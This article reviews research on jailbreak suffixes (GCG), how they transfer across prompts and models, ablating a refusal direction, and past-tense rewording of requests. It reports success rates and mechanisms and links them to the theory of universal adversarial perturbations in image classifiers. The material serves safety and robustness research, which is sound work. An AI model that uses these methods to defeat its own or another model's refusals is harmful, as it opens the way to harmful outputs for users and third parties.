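# What Cross-Prompt Transfer of Jailbreaks Reveals About How Shallow Refusal Training Is

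## Refusal training, adversarial suffixes and three meanings of shallow

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, as stories or role-plays. Automated searches produce others, which usually look like gibberish. A string found this way for one harmful request often works on requests about unrelated subjects. Some researchers take this as a sign that refusal is shallow, meaning that it is a small addition to the model and depends on a single internal mechanism that one intervention can disable. Whether they are right depends partly on what "shallow" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

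### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A base model has at most a weak habit of declining requests. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful ones through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. No dataset can hold every wording of every harmful request. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) points out that refusal training therefore depends on the model generalizing from a few examples per kind of harm.

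*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods of refusal training on the same base models with closely matched data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In preference optimization, it sees a better and a worse answer to each request and learns to favour the better one. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds to each example an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 65.5% of a test set that mixed plain harmful requests with simple jailbreaks. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 34.3%, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning to 6.7% and preference optimization to 1.2%. All three methods also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that looked suspicious, from 6.0% to between 34% and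 60%.

### The adversarial suffix

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless, that an attacker appends to an otherwise unchanged harmful request. Wallace and colleagues described a forerunner in 2019, called "universal triggers", which are short token sequences that degrade a model's performance on almost any input. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that a ten-token trigger cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 0.4%.

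Current work on this subject begins with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). This search repeatedly swaps tokens in a string and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to comply. It needs access to the model's weights, so they ran it on open models. One suffix built on 25 harmful requests then worked on 98% of 100 new requests on Vicuna-7B, and another worked on 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

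Zou and colleagues also tried suffixes from open models on commercial ones. No short suffix succeeded on more than 47.4% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5. When a request counted as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. They suggested that the rates were high on the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs, which made the source and target models similar.

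Those numbers no longer hold for commercial systems. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried suffixes built on Vicuna a year later, 47% worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes from a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and found success rates below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with roughly 22 to 36% on larger Qwen models. That test used prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so it bears on refusal only by analogy. Both results measure transfer from one model to another, so they don't show how widely a suffix built on GPT-5 itself would work across requests to GPT-5.

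### Transfer between requests and transfer between models

Cross-prompt transfer occurs when a suffix found for one request also works on other requests to the same model. Cross-model transfer occurs when a suffix found on one model also works on another. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call these "intra-model" and "inter-model" transfer.

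Suffixes can transfer across prompts without transferring reliably across models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and found cross-model transfer unreliable even within a family. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Yet on models whose refusal training consisted of supervised fine-tuning alone, most suffixes that worked on the requests used in the search also worked on new requests from five separate benchmarks. Cross-prompt transfer is the relevant evidence for how one model implements refusal, because cross-model transfer is evidence about what different models have in common, which may be training data as much as anything to do with refusal.

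In red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures, a "universal jailbreak" is one method that gets answers to most questions in a prohibited domain, such as biological weapons. The method need not be a suffix. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) observed in *Jailbroken* that jailbreaks can work regardless of the request and still be readable to a person. A readable method can also combine several tricks, in which case its success across many questions is weak evidence about any single mechanism.

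To measure cross-prompt transfer, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) defines a suffix's universality score as the share of a fixed set of harmful requests on which the suffix succeeds.

The score alone doesn't show how much the suffix contributed, which requests it broke, or how it was found. If the model would have answered 10 of those 30 requests anyway, the suffix contributed only 20 percentage points, which is why Meade and colleagues subtract the success rate without the suffix. Two suffixes that each score 30% might break the same 30 requests, perhaps because the model refuses those less reliably, or 60 different ones. Zou and colleagues built their suffixes on 25 requests at once, so the search selected for generality. It is more surprising when a suffix built on a single request generalizes, because its search had no such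 pressure. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many such suffixes do.

### Activations, directions and projection

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's activation. Researchers can treat these vectors as points in a space and find the direction from one group of points to another. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) defines the refusal direction as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean activation on harmless ones.

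Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose activations average (5, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference, v = (3, 4), which has length 5. We find how far an activation extends along v by multiplying its coordinates by the matching coordinates of v, adding the products and dividing by the length of v. This gives (15 + 20)/5 = 7 for the harmful average and (6 + 4)/5 = 2 for the harmless average.

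Now take a harmful request with activation (6, 3). It reaches (18 + 12)/5 = 6, close to the harmful average. Its projection onto v is the part of it that lies along v:

((a · v) / (v · v)) v = (30/25) × (3, 4) = (3.6, 4.8)

Subtracting the projection leaves (2.4, −1.8), whose component along v is 0. This subtraction is called ablating the direction. When Arditi and colleagues did this to 13 open chat models, the models largely stopped refusing.

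Suppose instead that an attacker adds a suffix and the activation moves from (6, 3) to (6, −2). Its reading along v is now (18 − 8)/5 = 2, the same as the average harmless request. The move has length 5, with components of 4 against the refusal direction and 3 at right angles to it. If refusal depended only on the reading along v, the model would treat this request as harmless, although its activation still lies 5 units from the harmless average. Any suffix that lowered the reading by 4 on every request would then work on nearly every request, which is the simplest explanation of why suffixes transfer.

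### Shallow in tokens, in dimensions and in coverage

In the most common sense, refusal training is shallow in tokens if it mainly changes the first few tokens of the model's reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this sense in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and gave a small example. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can push the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model then looks safe because the product is 0, but if anything makes the model start with that token, the rest follows with certainty.

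They also explain why ordinary training would stop there. People write example refusals that refuse from the start, not partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for its own replies, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for what follows one. Recent papers such as *ShallowDefend* (2026) still use "shallow" in this sense without further comment, though how many tokens deep a given model's training goes has to be measured.

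Refusal is shallow in dimensions if it depends on one or a few directions in activation space. This claim is about what the model computes before and while it replies. It comes mainly from the ablation by Arditi and colleagues.

Refusal is shallow in the third sense, coverage, if it holds on inputs like those in training but fails on unfamiliar ones. Wei and colleagues called the cause "mismatched generalization": pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it never saw refused. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as judge, complied with 1% of direct harmful requests, but with 88% when they put the requests in the past tense and allowed 20 attempts each. The gap was in the training data, and adding examples closed it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on a mixture with 5% past-tense refusals cut that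 model's compliance rate from 74% to 0%, but its refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%.

None of these properties implies the others. Suppose a model checks one direction in its activations at every token and stops writing once the value is high. Its refusal would be shallow in dimensions, because removing that direction disables it, but deep in tokens, because forcing a harmful opening doesn't help an attacker. A model with fifty independent refusal triggers that act only on the opening words would be deep in dimensions but shallow in tokens. Coverage can also vary independently, since a single direction could respond to harmful requests in every language, tense and cipher, while fifty directions could all respond only to plain English. R2D2 comes close to being a real example of this last separation. Its developers trained it against GCG suffixes, yet the attack success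 rate still rose from 23% to 98% when Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed the tense of the requests.

Researchers also use "shallow" in other senses. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the suffix mechanism shallow because it acts through the chat template tokens, the fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that depth might also mean how well safety survives later fine-tuning.

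### From transfer to shallowness, step by step

The argument that transfer reveals shallow refusal training has four steps:

1. Suffixes found for some requests work on others.
2. So different requests share a mechanism that the suffix disrupts.
3. So that mechanism has few dimensions.
4. So refusal training is shallow.

Researchers can show that suffixes transfer by counting how often they work. The test needs requests that were not used to find the suffix, a baseline without the suffix, several models, and a judge that can distinguish a harmful answer from one that only begins by agreeing.

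A shared mechanism is harder to establish. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that transfer between models is only consistent with a common structure, whereas "cross-prompt transfer requires one". Its evidence is a transfer rate of 51.3% on Mistral-7B, where suffixes did not tend to work better on the kind of harm they came from. Success rates alone don't justify "requires", because one string could disturb different requests in different ways, or it could act on something other than refusal, such as how much weight the model gives to the request. To settle this, researchers have to block one pathway inside the model and see whether the suffix stops working across requests.

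A shared mechanism also isn't necessarily small. A thousand requests could all pass through the same mechanism with a hundred dimensions. To show that it has only a few, researchers would need experiments that remove directions one at a time and check whether refusal survives, or a theory that derives transfer from geometry. Such a theory exists for universal perturbations, which are single small changes to pixel values that make an image classifier mislabel most images.

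The inference from few dimensions to shallow training needs the most care, because it draws a conclusion about training from the mechanism that training produced. At best, it applies to shallowness in the sense of few dimensions, and supporting it requires comparing models that went through different kinds of refusal training. Nguyen and colleagues found that the training method changes where refusal sits in the network. In two of their three models, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after imitation or preference training but rose gradually after reasoning-augmented training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that finding localized components for refusal does not show that safety as a whole is an appended filter.

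Wertheizer and colleagues measured cross-prompt transfer below 1% on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and conclude that transfer is "an artifact of insufficient safety training". If so, transfer is evidence of poor refusal training in particular models, and tells us less about refusal training in general. The low figures may partly reflect the choice of suffixes, since the main test used suffixes from five different models, and Zou and colleagues had reached 98% on the same Vicuna model with a suffix built for it. Still, Llama-3-8B is also among the models in which Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing one direction. Refusal can apparently be shallow in the number of dimensions it depends on, even in a model where suffixes hardly transfer, so a low universality score is not evidence that refusal is deep.

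## Geometric theory of perturbations that fool most images

The best-developed theory of why one change can work on many inputs is about image classifiers, which give each image one label from a fixed list. It attributes universal perturbations, which fool a classifier on most images, to the shape of the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs where the assigned label changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. Adding a fixed vector to the input of a linear function changes the output by the same amount whatever the input is. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the image it is added to, and that perturbations therefore carry over from one image to another. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional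 Networks* (2018) explains universal perturbations on the same basis.

### One perturbation for 50,000 images

The discovery itself came from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Write x for an image, which is a list of d pixel values, k(x) for the label the classifier gives it, and v for a list of d changes. Then v is universal if it meets two conditions:

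‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v to ξ. The second requires v to change the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of images, so δ is the largest fraction on which v may fail. With δ = 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of images. The fooling rate is the fraction of images whose label v actually changes.

The experiments used six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under the max-norm limit, no pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people barely notice. For each network, the researchers computed one perturbation from 10,000 training images and added it to 50,000 other images. They then tested each perturbation on the other five networks.

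| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The fooling rates were at most two percentage points higher on the images used to compute the perturbations, so the perturbations were hardly fitted to those images. Transfer between networks was weaker, and strongest between closely related ones such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. That fits the view that cross-model transfer depends on what the models have in common.

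A perturbation computed from only 500 images still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images. Those 500 images cover at most half of the 1,000 classes, so the perturbation must exploit something the classes share, unless it fooled only images from the classes used to compute it. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) reports a fooling rate of about 60% on one network using 64 images. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that need no training images and also lists a method that exceeded 90% on all five networks compared.

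The perturbed images didn't scatter over the 1,000 labels. On GoogLeNet, most of them ended up with one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere. (Other researchers take the perturbation to be a feature that the network recognises.)

### Boundaries that face the same way

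Random noise of the same size fools far fewer images. In a test on CaffeNet, both perturbations had a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. The universal perturbation fooled 85% of images, while a random vector fooled 10%.

Random noise is weak because images have many dimensions. The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label runs along the normal to the decision boundary near that image. A random vector spreads its length over d perpendicular directions, so only about 1/√d of it lies along the normal, and it must be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation. For most ImageNet images, this comes to a length of about 20,000, ten times that of the universal perturbation. If the normals near different images were unrelated, no single vector could do much better than random noise. The universal perturbation did much better, so the normals must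 be related.

To check this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the normal to the decision boundary for many images, scaled each normal to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how much the normals lie along each of a set of perpendicular axes, in decreasing order. A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, so all its normals are parallel and only the first singular value is above zero. If the normals pointed in random directions, the singular values would fall slowly. The values for CaffeNet fell fast, so most of its normals lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

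They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 axes and added it to images they had not used to find those axes. It fooled 38% of them. Restricting random noise to this subspace therefore nearly quadrupled its success rate, but the optimised perturbation still fooled far more images, at 85%. The researchers attributed the gap to the search, which picks the best direction in the subspace instead of a random one.

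### The flat-boundary theorem

A year later, much the same team turned the observation into a theorem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, set the distance from each image to the boundary at 1 for simplicity and made two assumptions. First, there is a subspace S with m dimensions that nearly contains the normals: for almost every image, the part of the unit normal that lies in S has length at least 1 − η. Second, the boundary is roughly flat near each image, in the sense that the label changes once a perturbation extends 1 unit along the normal, in at least one of its two senses. Then there is a vector v of length at most

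ρ = √(e·m) / (δ(1 − η)), where e ≈ 2.718,

such that for at least a share 1 − δ of images, either x + v or x − v gets a new label.

The proof is an averaging argument. Draw v at random from S with length ρ. It typically extends about ρ/√m along any given direction in S, because its length is spread over only m dimensions. The formula for ρ makes v long enough that, for each image separately, the chance of crossing the boundary is at least 1 − δ. The average share of images that a random v fools is therefore also at least 1 − δ, so at least one v must fool that share or more.

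Take an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so that d = 150,528. Suppose the normals lie exactly in a subspace of 100 dimensions (m = 100, η = 0) and allow failure on 20% of images. The bound is

ρ = √(2.718 × 100) / 0.2 ≈ 16.5 / 0.2 ≈ 82,

while random noise needs a length of about √150,528 ≈ 388.

This comparison understates the subspace's advantage, because 388 is only the typical scale and includes no allowance for failure. If the boundaries were perfectly flat, adding or subtracting a random vector of length 388 would cross the boundary for only about 32% of images. Reaching 80% would require a length of about 1,530. A random vector from the subspace would need a length of only about 40, so the theorem's 82 is roughly twice what is necessary. At the same success rate, using the subspace reduces the required length by a factor of √(d/m), or about 39.

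Because the theorem allows the sign of v to be chosen for each image, it proves only that a universal direction exists, a weaker result than the original definition of a universal perturbation requires. For example, suppose a linear classifier separates two classes of equal size. Any v that pushes one class toward the boundary pushes the other away from it, so a fixed v can fool at most half of the images, although v and −v together can fool all of them.

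The bound was also too large to explain what happens in deep networks. In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, every normal is the difference between two class vectors, so the normals span at most 999 dimensions. That already raises the bound from 82 to about 261. The team reported that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes, which raises the bound further. Yet the universal perturbations found in practice are much smaller.

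### The curved-boundary theorem

The same paper therefore considers curved boundaries. If you walk parallel to a long straight wall, you never hit it, but you soon do if the wall curves around you. A boundary that bends toward the image in this way has positive curvature, and a sideways step, perpendicular to the normal, can then change the label.

Suppose there is a subspace S with m dimensions along which the boundary bends toward almost every image. More exactly, take a random direction v in S and look at the slice of image space that contains both v and the normal. With probability at least 1 − β, the boundary in that slice has curvature of at least κ, where a larger κ means a tighter bend. This has to hold over the whole distance that the perturbation covers, and not just at the nearest boundary point. Then some vector v of length at most

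ρ = (1/κ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. This time v has a fixed sign, as in the original definition.

With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 21.5 + 10 = 31.5 at a curvature of 0.01 and 2.1 + 3.2 = 5.3 at a curvature of 0.1. Both are well below the flat theorem's 82. Increasing the number of dimensions m raises the bound in the flat theorem but lowers it here at the same curvature, because m is in the denominator. Universality in this theorem comes from curvature that images share, and the theorem does not require the shared directions to be few.

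In the networks the team measured, the decision boundary seemed to curve strongly along only a few shared directions. For LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the researchers used 100 training images to find the directions along which the boundary curved most on average. On 1,000 other images, the average curvature in the subspace spanned by these directions was strongly positive as long as the subspace was small. Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of images at one fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool most images. The 2016 search did about as well, but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of normals did worse on the same network, so the team preferred the explanation based on curvature.

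The second reason is that the perturbations found by the 2016 search pointed in directions where the boundary was strongly curved, even though the search uses no information about curvature. The boundary was almost flat in random directions. The curved subspaces of LeNet and another network also overlapped, which would explain why perturbations transfer between models.

### Later tests of the theory

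Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, studied how the shared curved directions affect classification when there is no attack. They moved images along one direction at a time and recorded the score of each class. One direction made a CIFAR-10 network label almost any image a frog, and another made it stop recognising frogs. Moving images along flat directions had almost no effect. When they kept only the components of the images along the most curved directions, the networks could often still classify them. The networks therefore use these directions to classify ordinary images.

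Jetley and colleagues argue that any suppression of the shared curved directions, which the 2017 paper had suggested as a defence, must reduce accuracy. They demonstrated this by shrinking images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before classification, which discards some of the information. Perturbations made for individual images then succeeded on 42% of images instead of 100%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 58% to 48%. Perturbations ten times as large still succeeded on 88% of images.

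It is less certain that curvature is the cause. Jetley and colleagues recovered much the same set of useful directions from per-image perturbations, without computing any curvature. Per-image perturbations are the normals of the first account, so the directions in the two accounts may often be the same. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a flat plane closely fitted 38 of 81 boundaries between pairs of digits. The flat account may be enough for such a network.

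*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about earlier measurements of how curved the boundaries of real networks are. Paiton and colleagues derived a formula for boundary curvature and tested it on spheres, where every curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, their formula was correct to within rounding error, while a formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2019 was off by about 150 on average. They allow that the earlier papers may have computed correct values for their own cases, which is hard to check without a derivation. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone measures curvature, and neither does the 85%, which comes from counting fooled images.

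Paiton and colleagues confirmed that, among CIFAR-10 networks, the more vulnerable ones have more strongly curved boundaries. But in normally trained networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from the image. This doesn't refute the theorem, because it needs positive curvature only along the shared subspace, and every boundary point they measured had curvature of both signs. They also built their subspaces from the directions in which the boundary was nearest to one particular image, whereas the theorem concerns directions that work across images. The theorem's central assumption still needs a test with the corrected formula.

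The evidence for shared directions is firmer. Gupta and colleagues compared a standard MNIST network with an adversarially trained one, which had been trained on attacks generated against it during training. For each network, they found the five main directions of its per-image perturbations and drew random vectors from the subspace these directions span. The vectors fooled 36% of images on the standard network and 1.7% on the adversarially trained one. The singular values of the adversarially trained network's perturbations also fell more slowly, so universality largely disappeared when the perturbations no longer shared a few main directions. Part of the drop is probably because adversarial training also moves the decision boundary further from the images.

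Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, while Gupta and colleagues could no longer fit a plane closely to any of the 81 boundaries after it. These findings can both be right, because a boundary can be nearly flat close to each image and still face a different way near each one, like the panels of a geodesic dome. That would also explain why the normals no longer share a small subspace.

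Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, objected that the assumptions of the 2017 theorems are hard to verify in practice. They replaced them with quantities that anyone with access to the model can estimate. One is the margin, the classifier's output divided by the length of its gradient, which approximates the distance to the boundary. The other is alignment, the share α of the gradient's length that lies in the chosen subspace. If the gradient is reasonably strong and steady, then the fooling rate for perturbations of size ε is at least

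P(margin ≤ c·ε) − (a correction for images where the alignment or the gradient is too weak),

where c grows with α. Perturbations thus work well when many images lie near the boundary and their gradients point into the same subspace. The measured fooling rates stayed above this bound on simulated data and on a network that tells handwritten 0s from 8s. These are easy cases, because a classifier with only two classes has a single boundary.

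Their fooling rate allows a different perturbation for each image within the subspace, so it describes a universal perturbation only when the subspace has one dimension. Even a random subspace can do well on this measure. If it has 1,505 of the 150,528 dimensions, the projection of a typical gradient onto it is about a tenth as long as the gradient itself, so perturbations confined to it need to be only about ten times as long as unrestricted ones. Successful attacks inside a small subspace are therefore weak evidence that the network has a special weakness there.

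### How many directions universality needs

One network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet by processing the same images in different orders. When scaled to length 1, no two had an inner product above 0.1, so every pair was at least 84 degrees apart. The perturbations drawn from the curved subspace on CIFAR-10 were just as varied. This variety is also why retraining a network on a handful of universal perturbations helps little.

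The flat theorem gives reason to expect such variety. If random vectors from the subspace fail to fool 20% of images on average, then at most half of them can fail on more than 40%, so at least half fool 60% of images or more. Universality is evidence that the boundary has a common structure near different images, but this structure need not be a single direction.

Small inner products between perturbations don't prove that there are many directions that change labels either. Suppose only the first of three coordinates matters, and every image changes label once it moves 1 unit along it. The perturbations (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) then both work on every image. Their inner product after scaling to unit length is 1/101, or about 0.01, even though both work only through the first coordinate. These proportions are realistic, since a perturbation of length 2,000 on CaffeNet was about 40 times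 as long as the typical distance to the boundary and could have pointed almost entirely in directions that had no effect. The singular values are better evidence for several directions in image classifiers, because they would drop to zero after the first if all normals were parallel. Likewise, two adversarial suffixes with no tokens in common might disable a language model's refusal through the same direction.

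At the other extreme, universality can arise without any special directions. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a class whose images evenly fill a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, nearly all of the ball's volume lies just under its surface, so a small shift in any direction moves most points outside it. If the ball has radius 1 and the shift has length ε, at least 1 − exp(−ε²d/8) of the points leave. With d = 150,528 and a shift of 1% of the radius, this bound is 85%. Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so this does not model an actual classifier, but it does show that universality alone does not imply a low-dimensional mechanism.

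### Where the analogy with text breaks down

The theory depends on adding the same vector v to every image. Text has no exact equivalent, because tokens are discrete while pixel values vary almost continuously. An attacker can't halve a suffix's effect by adding half of it, or add its negative, so a theorem that lets the attacker choose between v and −v doesn't apply to suffixes as it stands. This matters less than it seems, because an attacker only wants to move harmful requests from refusal to compliance and doesn't need to move harmless ones the other way. Dohmatob and colleagues define their fooling rate in this one-sided way, so their version is the closest match to jailbreaks.

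Text also lacks a natural limit on the size of a perturbation. Universality is surprising for images because the perturbation must be small. Without that limit, one could replace every photograph with the same picture of a frog and change nearly all the labels. One can limit the number of tokens in a suffix, but that number is a poor measure of how far the suffix moves the input, since the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request and a long string of gibberish can leave it intact. The jailbreak case is still not trivial, because its test of success is stricter. An image attack only has to change the label, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model answer the original request, so the model must still understand that request with the suffix attached.

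The most serious difference is that the shift a fixed suffix produces depends on the request. In pixel space, v displaces every image by the same amount by definition. If h(p) is the activation at the point where a language model begins its reply to request p, then appending suffix s shifts that activation by h(p + s) − h(p). This shift varies with p because the model computes the activation from the request and the suffix together. The theorems therefore don't directly apply to suffixes. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) mentions a universal perturbation for text classifiers that avoids this problem, but it is a vector, not a string that a user could type.

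The geometry could still apply inside the model if the boundary between refusing and complying faces a similar way for different requests and the suffix consistently pushes activations across it. The shifts need not be equal. With the refusal direction (3, 4) from the earlier example, a shift of (0, −5) lowers the reading along it by 20/5 = 4, and a shift of (−4, −2) also lowers it by (12 + 8)/5 = 4, although the two shifts point in quite different directions. Researchers can check both conditions by measuring activations rather than assume they hold by analogy with images.

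Refusal also has fewer possible outcomes than ImageNet classification. A network with 1,000 classes has boundaries between many pairs of classes, yet the normals to those boundaries lie mostly in a small subspace. The choice between refusing and complying is closer to a two-class problem, which has one boundary, with a single normal if the boundary is flat. Some of the low dimensionality of refusal might therefore come from the small number of outcomes, however thorough the training was.

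## Experiments that treat universal perturbations as features

A rival account holds that a universal perturbation is itself a feature, a pattern the network uses to tell classes apart. On this view, it fools the network on most images because it is strong evidence for some class and outweighs whatever the images contain. This explanation doesn't require the decision to depend on only a few directions. If it also holds for adversarial suffixes, we can learn little from cross-prompt transfer about how many dimensions refusal has.

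### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The account starts from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

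E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose f averages 0.5 on one class and −0.5 on the other. Then the first quantity is 0.5 and the feature is useful. If an invisible perturbation can move f by 0.8 on any image, the second quantity is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the feature now points to the wrong class. Such a feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using such a feature.

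Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations exploit such features by building a relabelled dataset. They took each training image, say of a dog, chose another class, say cat, and added an imperceptible perturbation that made an existing network classify the image as a cat. They labelled the altered image "cat", trained a new network on the resulting dataset, and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing about real cats.

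| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is stronger evidence because a network that relies on visible shapes would score close to zero there. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", such a network will call the real dogs in the test set cats. The new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also held for real photographs.

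The same features could explain why perturbations transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were fooled most often by the original network's perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others and teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how research groups that were initially sceptical of the Ilyas experiment replicated and extended it.

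*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later challenged what should count as a feature. Li and colleagues trained networks on images that contained only non-robust features. When trained with labels on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, these networks reached 64.5% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave. With a diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, the figure was 14.1%, compared with 86.1% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their conclusion affects what we can learn about the world from these features, but a perturbation can work as long as the network relies on the shortcut.

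### Perturbations that outweigh the image

Ilyas and colleagues made a separate perturbation for each image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, asked whether a universal perturbation acts as a feature on its own. Before it picks a label, a network computes a score for every class. They recorded the full list of scores for the image alone, for the perturbation alone and for the two added together, and compared the lists using the Pearson correlation:

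r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

Here cov is the covariance of the two lists and σ is the standard deviation of each. A value of 1 means the lists have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

They first tried the measure on two photographs added together. The scores for the sum correlated at 0.88 with those for one photograph and at 0.19 with those for the other, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". In a test with 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of its two photographs 445 times, and in 96% of those cases it was the label of the photograph with the higher correlation.

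Zhang and colleagues then added to the photograph a universal perturbation designed to make the network VGG-19 classify images as sea lions. The resulting scores followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph, so the photograph acted as noise. When the perturbation was instead made for that one photograph, the label changed but the scores still resembled the photograph's. The main comparison used a single photograph, but a second test supports the result.

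If images are only background noise to a universal perturbation, the choice of images used to compute it should hardly matter. Perturbations computed from GoogLeNet's own training images made the network assign 59.9% of test images to the chosen class. Perturbations computed from three unrelated photograph collections had success rates between 58.9% and 60.0%. White images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to look something like a photograph.

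The sea lion evidence in these perturbations is largely specific to one network, even though people can make out sea-lion-like shapes in them. When Zhang and colleagues applied a perturbation made for one network to another, fewer than 2% of images were classified as sea lions, except between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, though many still received a wrong label. If the original network were responding to a faint picture of a sea lion, other networks should have classified many more of the images as sea lions.

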